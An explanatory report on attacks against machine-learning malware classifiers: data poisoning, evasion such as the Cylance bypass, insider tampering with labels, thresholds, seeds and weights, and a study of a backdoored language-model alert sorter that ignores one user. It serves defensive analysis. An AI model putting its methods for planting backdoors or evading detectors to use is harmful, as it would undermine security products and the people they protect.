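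This guarantee is stated as a number of files, so the vendor doesn't need to know whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned files or their share of the training set. But the guarantee covers few files. Severi and colleagues note that when a standard set of 50,000 training images was split into 250 parts, the method could guarantee only half of its predictions against nine added or removed images. To guarantee a verdict against 12,000 planted files, the example vendor would need more than 24,000 models, each trained on about 830 files. To guarantee one against 100 planted files, it would need just over 200 models, each trained on nearly 100,000 files, even if all the models agreed. That is feasible, but an attacker could respond by uploading a few hundred more files.

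Researchers have since improved the method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each part of the data to train several models, though Severi and colleagues call the gains modest. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the internals of the individual neural networks to calculate how well the vote withstands false labels. *RPP* (2026) instead guarantees detection of a poisoned example, but only if the trigger is larger than a certain size.

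The main obstacle to voting methods is the amount of computation and data they need. According to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), they can require thousands of models, each of which must examine every new file, and potentially thousands of times more data than a single classifier. Severi and colleagues rule out certified defences for security products altogether because these defences reduce accuracy too much to meet the products' strict limits on false positives.

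### Measuring a pipeline's own resistance

A vendor can instead poison copies of its own classifier to measure how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) plant a deliberately easy test backdoor, with a trigger that covers 5% of each input, and train models at poisoning rates from 0.001% to 1%. The *resistance point* is roughly the rate at which the backdoor reaches half of its maximum success.

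Realistic backdoors should need more poison than this easy one, so the resistance point is a cautious estimate. Engineers can compare it with the share of data that an attacker could plausibly supply. If the resistance point is too low, they can limit how much data each contributor supplies, add trusted data or look for training settings that better resist the test backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried this on four image datasets and one text dataset. The numbers of planted examples in the table are derived from the size of each training set.

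| Dataset | Training examples | Resistance point | Planted examples | Resistance point after tuning | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (text) | 2,490 | 0.402% | 10 | 1.566% | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.006% | 3 | 0.032% | 2.8 |
| FashionMNIST | 60,000 | 0.035% | 21 | 0.120% | 2.2 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 0.031% | 50 | 0.121% | 1.4 |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 0.004% | 51 | 0.010% | 3.3 |

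Better settings made the models 2.5 to 5.3 times as resistant but lowered accuracy by one to three points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 15 points at roughly ten times the original resistance and by 42 points at about a hundred times.

The original resistance points support neither a fixed share nor a fixed number of planted examples. ImageNet has 26 times as many images as CIFAR-10 and needed 17 times as many planted ones, so the share was similar. But CelebA has 65 times as many examples as RTE and needed only five times as many planted ones. The tasks and models differ too much for these comparisons to be conclusive.

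The method has two drawbacks for a malware vendor. First, all the tests used neural networks on images or text, and nobody has shown that an equally easy test backdoor exists for decision trees trained on Windows programs. Second, settings that stop a model from learning a few planted examples can also stop it from learning rare real ones. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, the more resistant settings made the model worse at recognising cats. A malware classifier would probably get worse at recognising small malware families and unusual harmless programs.

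The same audit could narrow the 120-fold gap. The vendor could plant the same test backdoor in random samples of 200,000, 2 million and 20 million of its own files, then compare the resistance points. If the number of planted files at that point stays about the same, the vendor should worry about 500 uploads a month. If it grows a hundredfold, the planted files' share of the training data matters instead. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 27 models for an audit, which is practical with boosted trees, and the vendor would not have to release any of them.

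## What does an attacker gain from knowing the model?

Knowing the model mostly saves an attacker time. Malware authors can often get past a classifier by watching its verdicts, and a copy of the model lets them do so faster and in private. Neither approach involves the training data, so criminals who only want to get a file past a security product usually have an easier option than poisoning.

### Why evasion doesn't need the training data

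If s(x) is the score that a finished classifier gives a file x, and t is the blocking threshold, an attacker looks for an altered file x′ that does the same harm but for which

s(x′) < t

The attacker only has to control the file, and malware authors always control their own files.

Suppose a malicious program scores 0.97 and the threshold is 0.90. An attacker who sees only verdicts can't tell a change that lowers the score to 0.91 from one that does nothing, because the product blocks the file either way. An attacker who sees the score can keep every change that lowers it. An attacker with the whole model can work out which changes will help before trying any. If the model is a neural network, they can calculate a *gradient*, which shows how much the score would change if each feature changed slightly. The example vendor's decision trees have no useful gradient because their scores change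 in jumps, but anyone who has the trees can read the tests that determine the score.

For the example vendor, three levels of knowledge would give an attacker the following:

| | Outputs only | Model extracted from the product | Full inside read access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Unlimited on a local product, but visible to the vendor if the model is in the cloud | Unlimited and private | Unlimited and private, including models not yet released |
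| Threshold | An estimate | Exact for the local model | Exact for every model |
| Features | Guesses | Those the product computes | All of them |
| Data filters | Unknown | Unknown | The rules and any models they use |
| Blind spots | Found by trial and error | Exception lists in the product | Exception lists and analysts' records of missed malware |

### What can an attacker do with outputs alone?

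In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, outsiders had enough access for white-box evasion in 4.1% of cases. When the attack did not require access to the model itself, the figure rose to 34.6%. Outsiders had the direct access needed for a backdoor in only 4.7% of cases, but this figure excludes poisoning through public data.

Companies tended to allow either very few queries or any number. About 37% of participants allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000 queries, the range that eight of the 11 black-box evasion papers in the comparison needed.

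Antivirus products that run on the customer's computer allow unlimited queries during the subscription. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026) tested 11 of them, ten commercial and one open-source, using only their verdicts. A criminal can buy the same subscription and test files just as freely.

If the product also reveals a score, an attacker may need few attempts. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, describes a contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Each page had to look the same as before, but seven detectors had to rate it less than 10% likely to be phishing. When Kaspersky's team joined, the leader already had the highest possible contest score after 343 queries, or about 34 per page.

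Commercial antivirus products can be harder to fool. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) used several tools to generate evasive malware and checked the results on VirusTotal, which then ran 70 engines. Most of the ten leading products examined in the paper resisted well, but some other engines fairly consistently missed files from most of the tools. An attacker who tested against one specific product would probably do better than these general-purpose tools did.

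### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber showed how much an attacker can learn from a shipped model. They chose Cylance's antivirus product partly because it relied heavily on a neural network. The product stored the model encrypted, but it also contained the key because it had to decrypt the model to use it. According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the researchers could run the product's scoring code on any file and see a score from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless.

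The product also contained a short list of exceptions, apparently added to correct earlier mistakes, and one was a popular video game. The researchers correctly suspected that the network itself had learned to rate programs like the game as safe. When they added text from the game to a well-known hacking tool, the tool's score rose from −852 to +999. Adding the same text got the ten leading malware programs of May 2019 past the product, along with nearly 90% of a larger set of 384.

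The CERT Coordination Center's security notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the bypass's reported success rate as about 85%, though Cylance's own tests found 50%. CERT judged that an attacker would need little effort. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the researchers said they weren't AI experts, and the analysis, bypass and write-up took them about a week. They had tried to get CrowdStrike's product too but found it harder to obtain, so controlling who can buy a product may slow attackers down.

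Cylance learned of the bypass on 18 July and released a fix on 21 July. The fix removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering and changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence. Skylight reported on 7 September that the bypass still worked on the home edition. The CERT notice warned that the remaining features would almost certainly allow similar bypasses, and that the same kind of analysis would probably work on other vendors' products.

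### What if only the features are known?

Kaspersky later ran a similar test on itself. *How to confuse antimalware neural networks* classifies attacks by which parts of the system run on the customer's computer. If the whole model runs there, an attacker can extract it. Often the product only computes the features there and sends them to a model in the cloud, so the attacker can extract the feature code but not the model. Sending the whole file to the vendor hides both the feature code and the model, but legal restrictions and the volume of traffic make it impractical to send every file.

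The researchers built a neural network similar to the one in their product and trained it on about 300 million files. With the threshold set for one false alarm in 100,000, it caught about 60% of malware. Using full knowledge of the network, they could then hide about 89% of the malware it had caught.

Next, they attacked without using the network's internals. They labelled new files with verdicts from either the full product or the original network, then trained stand-in models of different designs on those files. Malware altered to fool a stand-in also fooled the original network about as often as in the white-box test, and sometimes more often, though the attack took more steps. So hiding the model gave little protection once the attacker knew how it computed its features.

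This test appears in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. AVID, which reproduces the entry, describes it as an attack on "one of Kaspersky's antimalware ML models". Kaspersky, however, says the test used a network similar to the product's, and that the product has other layers of detection, so fooling the network alone would not get malware past it. The researchers also found no universal trick like the one that beat Cylance. Making the same addition to every file hid only 17% of the malware.

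Some criminals wouldn't need to alter their malware. The network missed about 40% of malware, so a criminal with five unrelated programs that did the same job could expect about two of them to get past it. An attacker who can test the programs privately can find out which ones.

### How much is a secret model worth?

The most careful measurement is in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), which attacks a neural network called Magika. Gmail uses Magika to identify the type of some attachments, so that it can send each one to the right malware scanner. Google had published the same model that Gmail used, so the researchers could attack it with full knowledge. By changing 13 bytes, they made it misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats while keeping the files valid.

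They also got one malicious PDF delivered through Gmail. They chose one that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and had to remove its file extension, which could make a recipient less likely to open it. The test therefore shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would work.

Nasr and colleagues then compared attackers with and without the model, ignoring whether the altered files would still open. With ten bytes changed, the attack worked 90% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the model and 35% when the attacker had a single stand-in model of the same design. Training more stand-ins closed most of this gap. Even if Google also kept secret which parts of a file the model reads, an attacker who trained up to 4,096 stand-ins could still succeed more than 90% of the time.

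A secret key worked much better. The defended model scrambles a file's bytes with the key before examining them, so a stand-in trained with another key learns different patterns. An attacker who had 512 stand-ins and could change 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Stronger scrambling made the model much less accurate. The defence adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google put it into Gmail. If the key leaked, Google could presumably retrain the model with a new one.

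Nasr and colleagues accept that the defence would not stop an attacker who could read the key and the model. An outsider can still test files directly against Gmail, which the researchers found worked better than using stand-ins.

The gap is even larger in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, but much of it may reflect the difficulty of altering malware without breaking it. A white-box attack fooled a Windows malware detector 100% of the time, and a black-box attack only 13%. The white-box attack changed feature values directly, whether or not a working program could have them, while the black-box attack altered real programs and kept them working. Training the detector to resist one attack gave it no useful protection against the other, so a vendor that tests only white-box changes to features could still be vulnerable to working malware that has been altered.

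### Why would anyone choose poisoning?

For someone trying to get malware past the example vendor's local classifier, the two methods compare roughly like this:

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A copy of the product and perhaps a week's work, as with Cylance | From about 500 uploads in a month to a million or more, depending on the attack |
| Delay | None once a file passes | Until the next monthly retraining, or longer if the vendor waits for labels to settle |
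| Certainty | The attacker can test the exact file before using it | The attacker must wait for the new model to find out whether it worked |
| Lifespan | Until the vendor recognises the file or fixes the weakness | Potentially as long as the planted files stay in the training archive |
| Reach | Usually one file at a time | One chosen program, or any malware that carries the trigger |

Evasion is cheaper, faster and more certain to work, which probably matters most to ordinary criminals. They don't need a long-lasting method if they can alter the next file just as cheaply. Retraining can undo an evasion by accident, and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that such attacks are especially impractical against network monitors whose models keep changing. Model changes are less of a problem for an attacker who can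 buy each new version of an antivirus product and test against it.

Poisoning suits a patient attacker who wants to hide many future programs, or who can't test them in advance because the classifier runs only on the vendor's servers. It can also make a product flag someone else's software, which evasion can't do because the attacker doesn't control the copies on customers' computers. The people who doctored harmless files in 2012 and 2013 had to change how the antivirus companies' systems classified the originals.

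### Do real attackers go to this trouble?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that attackers mostly don't use gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident involving gradients or the carefully altered inputs called adversarial examples. They also asked a security company for data from its phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to sort. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

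They also point out that a classifier is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones are meant to stop attacks that rely on many queries. The result is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which change worked. Researchers rarely consider how much money or time an attack takes. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own time.

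An attack that uses fewer queries isn't always faster. In a 2021 phishing contest, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker short of time might prefer the third-placed team's approach.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders normally can't see or query a network monitor's model, and that the most practical attacks make simple changes without doing either.

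The lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence than it may seem. A company that finds malware its classifier missed can't easily tell whether the author used a gradient, a week of trial and error or luck, and successful attackers rarely reveal their methods. Apruzzese and colleagues say of their claim, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Nasr and colleagues accept the general point but describe Gmail as an exception, because fooling Magika was easier than disguising malware from a specialised scanner.

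Knowing the model can also help attackers who never compute a gradient. Skylight's researchers found a simple attack by reverse-engineering the model, reading its exception list, making a guess and checking the score.

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews with 28 organisations in which companies using machine learning named poisoning as the threat they feared most. The earlier survey by Grosse and colleagues cites the same interviews, but its respondents seemed to worry more about ordinary security problems, such as stolen access and botnets, than about attacks on machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise say that security practitioners haven't made defences against such attacks a priority.

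These positions conflict less than they seem to. Twenty-eight organisations are too few to show how common poisoning is, and people can reasonably fear an attack that is rare but hard to notice and slow to undo. Poisoning can also be simple. The spammers who reported their own messages to Gmail as "not spam" only had to click a button many times. The argument about gradients is a good reason to doubt elaborate attacks of either kind, but not to ignore simple poisoning.

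### The insider who can only read

An insider with only read access can't plant a backdoor directly, but can tell an outsider how to attack. The best-known recent case at a security vendor shows that criminals look for such insiders, but it doesn't show that anyone has used one to attack a classifier.

In October 2025, CrowdStrike, a large American security company, dismissed an insider for sharing pictures of his computer screen. A criminal group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted the pictures on Telegram. The pictures showed company dashboards, including a link to a login panel, according to Arghire's *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach*. CrowdStrike said its systems "were never compromised", that customers remained protected and that it had passed the case to the police. It is unclear whether the insider was an employee, a contractor or someone at a partner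 company.

The $25,000 figure comes from the criminals. Arghire reports that they claimed to have paid it for data, network access and authentication cookies, which are small files that can let someone into an account without a password. According to The Stack, a technology news site, they said they had offered that sum for network access and had received cookies, but that CrowdStrike caught the insider before they could use the cookies. The group had also claimed at first to have broken in through one of CrowdStrike's suppliers, and CrowdStrike denied any compromise. Both are good reasons to be cautious about the rest of the group's story.

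Neither report says that the insider could see a classifier, its training data or its filters. In this case, someone inside a security vendor passed internal information to criminals, who say they were willing to pay for more. The leak required little technical skill. Photographing a screen doesn't require copying a file, so controls on copying may not detect it.

An attacker would have little reason to pay a bribe of that size for a model that ships in a product, since Skylight analysed one in about a week. The bribe would make more sense for something that never leaves the company, such as a cloud model, a secret key or the rules for choosing training data.

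### How reading the filters helps an outsider poison

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a fictional scenario set in 2028 in which foreign agents steal the passwords of engineers at a company that makes language models, and study how it filters its training data. The agents then fill public code collections with poisoned examples that the filters will accept. The company collects these examples as training data, so the agents never have to edit the training set themselves.

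The same approach could greatly reduce the number of uploads needed to poison the example vendor's classifier. If the vendor picks a fifth of its feed at random, an attacker who needs 100 planted files has to upload about 500, or about 11,000 if the vendor also uses the filter that Dolejš and colleagues tested.

An attacker with a copy of the filter can test thousands of files privately and upload only those that pass, which reduces the number of uploads needed back to 500. If they also know how the vendor chooses files from the feed, they might make almost every upload meet those criteria and need little more than 100. The filter would still limit which files the attacker could use, but it would no longer increase the number of uploads needed.

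This calculation assumes the attacker can make files that both pass the filter and poison the model. Passing the filter may require changes that weaken the attack, and nobody has measured that trade-off with a stolen filter. The saving could also be temporary, since the vendor can retrain its filter.

Other internal information would help in different ways:

- The training set would let an attacker plan with the real data instead of a substitute, which roughly doubled the success rate in the experiments by Suciu and colleagues.
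- The complete feature list would show which parts of a file the classifier ignores, and so where to hide content for label spoofing.
- The holdout set would show which malware the vendor checks before each release, so the attacker could choose a target that it doesn't cover.
- The retraining schedule would show when to upload.

Random selection limits some of this, because an insider can't reveal a choice that the vendor hasn't made yet. Cinà and colleagues recommend collecting data at varying times and places. If the example vendor picks a random fifth of the feed after the uploads arrive, the attacker still needs about 500 uploads to get 100 files selected, however much they have read.

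### When is secrecy a sound assumption?

A vendor should treat any model that runs on customers' computers as public from the day it ships. Encryption may delay an attacker, but the product has to decrypt the model to use it. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023) examines the phishing detector in Google Chrome, which includes an image classifier. The detector protects billions of users, and any of them could study it. A model also stops being secret if the vendor publishes a copy, as Google did with Magika, even if the working copy stays on a server.

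A cloud model is only partly secret if the product computes the model's features on the customer's computer. In Kaspersky's experiment, an attack that used only the feature code and the product's verdicts worked about as well as one that used the full model.

A vendor can reasonably assume that outsiders don't know the model if the model and its features stay on the vendor's servers, no close copy is public, and users see only a verdict. The assumption is stronger if the vendor also limits queries, delays the answer or mixes in evidence from other systems. Outsiders can still guess, but each guess takes effort and gives the vendor a chance to notice. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences are worth having even if they work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because most real attackers are like that.

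None of this holds against an insider who can read the servers. A vendor can prepare for a leak by relying on secrets it can replace in the next monthly retraining, such as a key or a random selection. But an attacker who has learned the feature list can use it for as long as the vendor keeps the same features.

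## What can an insider change in the model or its training?

An insider with write access can get malware past a classifier without uploading any files, and sometimes without changing the model. Such an insider avoids most of the obstacles that outsiders face, including antivirus labels, data filters and the need to upload many files. To plant 20,000 files in the example vendor's training set (0.1% of the total), an outsider has to upload about 100,000 in a month. An engineer who can edit the training set after filtering could add 20,000 entries in minutes.

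For the example vendor, the places an insider could tamper with look like this:

| Place | Who normally has write access | What an insider could change | What trace would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Analysts and owners of the labelling rules | Mark malware as harmless, or the reverse | The wrong label, and who changed it if the database keeps a log |
| Allow-list | Analysts and support staff who correct false alarms | Exempt one file, or everything from one publisher | The entry itself, among many honest ones |
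| Training data after filtering | Data engineers | Add, remove or repeat examples | A mismatch with the filter's output, if the vendor keeps both |
| Training code | Machine-learning engineers, build accounts and software agents | How much each example influences the model | An entry in the code's history, unless the insider alters only the copy on the training machine |
| Random seed | The same people and accounts | Which of many similar models the vendor gets | Almost none |
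| Finished model | Machine-learning and release engineers | The numbers or tests inside the model | A changed file, if someone recorded the original's digital fingerprint |
| Software that runs the model | Product developers and build accounts | The features going in, or the score coming out | An entry in the product's code history |
| Threshold | Release engineers | How suspicious a file must look before the product blocks it | A changed number in the settings |

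Some of these changes last much longer than others. If the vendor retrains from scratch every month, an edit to the finished model lasts a month at most. A wrong label in the archive affects every later model, and an allow-list entry works until someone removes it.

### Exceptions and thresholds

The two simplest changes require no knowledge of machine learning. Vendors routinely put harmless files that their classifiers keep flagging on an allow-list, and the product then lets those files through whatever their score. A dishonest entry on the list wouldn't look unusual. If the entry identifies one exact file, the attacker needs another entry for each new version. An entry that exempts everything from one publisher is much more powerful. If the attacker can sign malware as that publisher, the signature works like a backdoor's trigger.

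For many attackers, adding an entry to the list would be better than a backdoor. The entry takes effect as soon as the vendor distributes the list, works every time and doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy. But anyone who reviews the list can read the entry. If the list ships inside the product, outsiders can read it too, as Skylight's researchers did with Cylance's.

Moving the threshold is a cruder method. If the product blocks anything scoring above 0.90, an insider who raises the threshold to 0.98 lets through a malicious program that scores 0.97, along with all other malware scoring between the two thresholds. The vendor would catch less malware but also get fewer false alarms, so the change could pass for an improvement. The threshold rose in much the same way after poisoning in the experiment by Dolejš and colleagues, but an insider would only have to edit one number.

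If the product allows different thresholds for different customers, an insider could weaken one company's protection and barely affect the vendor's overall figures.

### What control of the labels adds

An outsider who wants a backdoor usually has to plant harmless files with correct labels. An insider can add the trigger to malware and label it harmless, which directly trains the classifier to treat files with the trigger as harmless.

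D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors* (2023). They attacked MalConv and AvastNet, two networks that read a program's raw bytes. They trained each network on 500,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, then updated each network with about 64,000 more, whose malware came from a later year. The attacker tampered only with the update, using a fixed sequence of bytes as the trigger.

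The table gives the highest share of triggered malware that each network missed. The insider's poisoning rate was 30%, and the outsider's was 30% for MalConv and 5% for AvastNet.

| Attacker | MalConv | AvastNet |
|---|---|---|
| Insider, strongest backdoor | 91% | 90% |
| Insider, stealthier backdoor | 79% | 82% |
| Outsider with correct labels | 8.5% | 39% |

The outsider achieved almost nothing against MalConv, which had missed 6% of the same malware before the attack. So the backdoor needed control of the labels to be strong. But a poisoning rate of 30% is very high, even for an insider, and would mean poisoning 6 million files in the example vendor's training set.

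The strongest backdoor also lowered overall accuracy, by 7.4 percentage points for MalConv and 4.4 for AvastNet. MalConv's recall on ordinary malware dropped from 93% to 79%, which any vendor should notice before release.

For the stealthier version, the attacker stopped training as soon as detection of ordinary malware began to fall. Recall ended about one point higher than before the update, but a vendor that expected a larger gain might notice. An update without the attack would have raised MalConv's recall to 96%, so the shortfall was small. It would have raised AvastNet's from 84% to about 98%, so a vendor that trained a second copy on trusted data would see a large gap between the two.

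D'Onghia and colleagues also tested an outsider who had the complete model, perhaps from a leak. This attacker's trigger was a pattern in the network's internal features rather than a fixed sequence of bytes, and many different byte sequences can produce that pattern. All the planted files were harmless and correctly labelled, yet MalConv missed every one of 4,000 triggered malicious files at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which the researchers give as 32 files.

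Success fell sharply when the attacker knew less. An attacker who knew the network's design and a fifth of its original training data hid 38% of the malware at a poisoning rate of 3%. One who knew only the design hid 32% at a rate of 9%. Read access to the model can therefore matter much more for poisoning than it did for evasion in Kaspersky's experiment. An insider who leaks the model might help a backdoor attack more than one who can alter labels, because an outsider who has the model needs to poison very few files.

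The backdoors with fixed triggers disappeared when the researchers retrained the networks on a small clean dataset. Against the internal trigger, they tried two published detectors:

- One mixes a file with pieces of other files and checks whether the verdict stays suspiciously stable. Triggered and ordinary files gave overlapping results.
- The other learns to recognise backdoored models from examples. After studying 400 practice models, half of them backdoored, it did little better than guessing. The cost of training kept the practice models small in number and limited their data, so a larger test might go better.

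### Training code and random seeds

An insider who controls the training code can change what the model learns without adding data. The code sets how often each example appears in training and how much it changes the model, so a few lines could give one planted file as much influence as thousands.

*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack of this kind. A compromised component in the training software detects examples that carry a hidden mark and strengthens their effect on the model. An outsider who knows the mark supplies the examples. With the component in place, backdoors that had almost never worked succeeded up to 100% of the time. On three image datasets, a single poisoned example was enough for a success rate above 97%.

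An outsider can gain much of an insider's power by publishing a malicious training component, because developers often install components that other people publish. The tests show that estimates of how many files an attack needs, whether 100 or 12,000, depend on the training software not being malicious. The tests used neural networks, so they don't show how well the method would work on the example vendor's decision trees.

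A less noticeable method is to choose a favorable random seed. A seed is the starting number for the random choices in training, such as which files the algorithm uses for each tree. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds perform about equally well overall but disagree on some files near the threshold. An insider could train several models without tampering with any of them, then release one that misses their malware.

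Suppose that a particular malicious program gets past 5% of the models the vendor might train. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 models misses it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The insider changes no data, labels or code. The vendor's archive would contain a normal model with a normal seed, and the only evidence would be records of the 19 models the insider discarded. But the insider needs malware that is already hard for the classifier to detect. If only one model in 10,000 would miss the program, 20 attempts would almost certainly fail.

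### Editing the finished model

D’Onghia and colleagues left out direct changes to a finished model. They thought such changes might require unrealistic control, or depend on none of the vendor's engineers noticing that someone had added or removed parts of the network. One of them, Federico Di Cesare, had already tried it on MalConv. In his master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, Di Cesare, in *TriggerOne*, started from a trained copy that other researchers had published, and put a backdoor into it in three ways:

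- He retrained the network on data that included triggered malware labelled harmless.
- He edited some of the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part responds to its input, so that the trigger would override the normal verdict.
- He replaced a small part of the network with a tiny one trained to recognise the trigger.

| Model | Triggered malware missed | Ordinary malware missed | Harmless files flagged |
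|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 32.4% | 0.1% |
| Retrained | 97.4% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Edited weights | 91.5% | 26.8% | 0.7% |
| Inserted network | 97.5% | 32.6% | 0.4% |

The original model was poor and would have missed some of the triggered malware anyway. But the edited weights must have hidden at least about 87% of the malware that the original could catch, and the inserted network at least 96%.

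The retrained model catches more malware than the original, but its false-positive rate is more than 70 times the 0.1% limit for production systems. The other two models flagged several times as many harmless files as the original, and a vendor with a strict limit might reject them for that reason alone. Di Cesare's test set included only a few hundred harmless files, so these small rates are rough estimates.

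He then tried four ways a buyer might detect or weaken the backdoors:

- **Checking accuracy on malware** exposed none of them. The largest loss on any of the three malware collections was about 2.5 points.
- **Removing the least active parts of the network** stopped two of the attacks. The share of triggered malware that the classifier missed fell to 28% with the edited weights and 27% with the inserted network, but stayed at 96% for the retrained model.
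- **Looking for extreme weights** exposed the edited model, where a few values were far outside the normal range. It gave no clear answer for the inserted network and found nothing unusual in the retrained one.
- **Further training of the last two layers on new malware** weakened all three backdoors. Triggered malware still escaped 81% of the time after retraining, 86% with edited weights and 62% with the inserted network.

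The two direct edits are therefore easier to find than a backdoor the network learned through ordinary training. But this may be because MalConv's simple structure forced Di Cesare to make large changes in one place. He suggests that a deeper network would let an attacker spread smaller changes over many layers.

An older experiment had already shown how small the changes can be. Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, limited how far any weight could move from its original value. Within that limit, they searched for weights that made this sum as small as possible:

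error on triggered inputs + λ × disagreement with the original model on ordinary inputs

The first part measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's chosen answer. The second penalises any other change in its behaviour, and λ sets the balance between them.

They tested the method on three tasks that sort text into two categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews, with two types of network for each. When each weight could change by at most 0.01, the backdoor worked 92–100% of the time, and the effect on ordinary accuracy ranged from a small gain to a loss of about four points. With a limit of 0.1, the backdoor always worked, and accuracy stayed within about a point of the original or improved.

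A search for extreme weights would probably miss changes this small. Garg and colleagues also note that converting a model to a less precise number format alters its weights slightly, so an attacker could pass off tampering as rounding. Cryptographers have since proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test of the model.

None of these experiments covers the example vendor's decision trees, which contain tests instead of adjustable weights. An insider could presumably change a few tests or add a tree that lowers the score when the trigger is present. A reviewer might understand an added tree more easily than thousands of slightly altered weights, but would have to look for it among hundreds of others.

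An insider can also change the software around the model instead of the model itself. The software might calculate one feature wrongly for certain files, or reduce the score just before comparing it with the threshold. Every test of the model file would still give normal results because the model is unchanged. Cloudflare's faulty feature file accidentally had a similar effect in 2025, without anyone retraining the classifier.

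### An alert sorter that ignores one user

Some companies now use language models to sort alerts from their security products. The supplier of such a model has had write access to it, even if they never worked for the company that uses it.

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical security team that adopts a fine-tuned model because it scores well on a benchmark. The model's publisher has trained it to dismiss every alert about one user, Alice. An attacker who takes over Alice's account could then work without the model passing on any warning.

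To test this, they wrote 1,000 simple artificial alerts, 850 of them benign. They added 100 malicious alerts about Alice, labelled them all benign, and held some of the combined data back for validation. They then fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion.

| Training | Llama accuracy | Alice's malicious alerts that Llama dismissed | Qwen accuracy | Alice's malicious alerts that Qwen dismissed |
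|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Clean data | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert about Alice. Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that a model can seem much better than the original even though it fails completely for one user.

The results support a weaker conclusion. The clean version of Qwen already dismissed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts, so poisoning had less to add there. More importantly, 85% of the original alerts were benign, so a model that called everything benign would score about 85%. The poisoned models all scored slightly less, at 82.7%, which is exactly 100% minus the untrained Qwen's 17.3%. If all the models faced the same validation alerts, these are the scores to expect if the untrained Qwen called everything malicious and the poisoned models called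 everything benign.

Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how many malicious alerts about other users the poisoned models caught, so it's unclear whether the models learned to ignore only alerts about Alice. If they ignored alerts about everyone, the security team would soon notice. The attack is plausible, since Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in fine-tuned language models in better-controlled experiments. But Karlsen and Eilertsen's experiment is weak evidence that a poisoned alert sorter could stay hidden, and they acknowledge that real alerts are far more varied than theirs.

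### The ByteDance intern

A dispute at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, shows how much damage an insider with ordinary access might do to training. In August 2024 the company dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with a research team's model training. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. It sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

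Reports of the damage vary widely. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) gave a figure of $10 million in its headline. ByteDance called rumours of losses in the millions of dollars and disruption to more than 8,000 graphics processors "seriously exaggerated" (Mo and Goh, Reuters). It said the interference had affected a research project but no official projects or other business.

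The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the company's demands for 8 million yuan and an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Tian accepts the award, which he says equals his wages for three years plus some of the company's legal costs.

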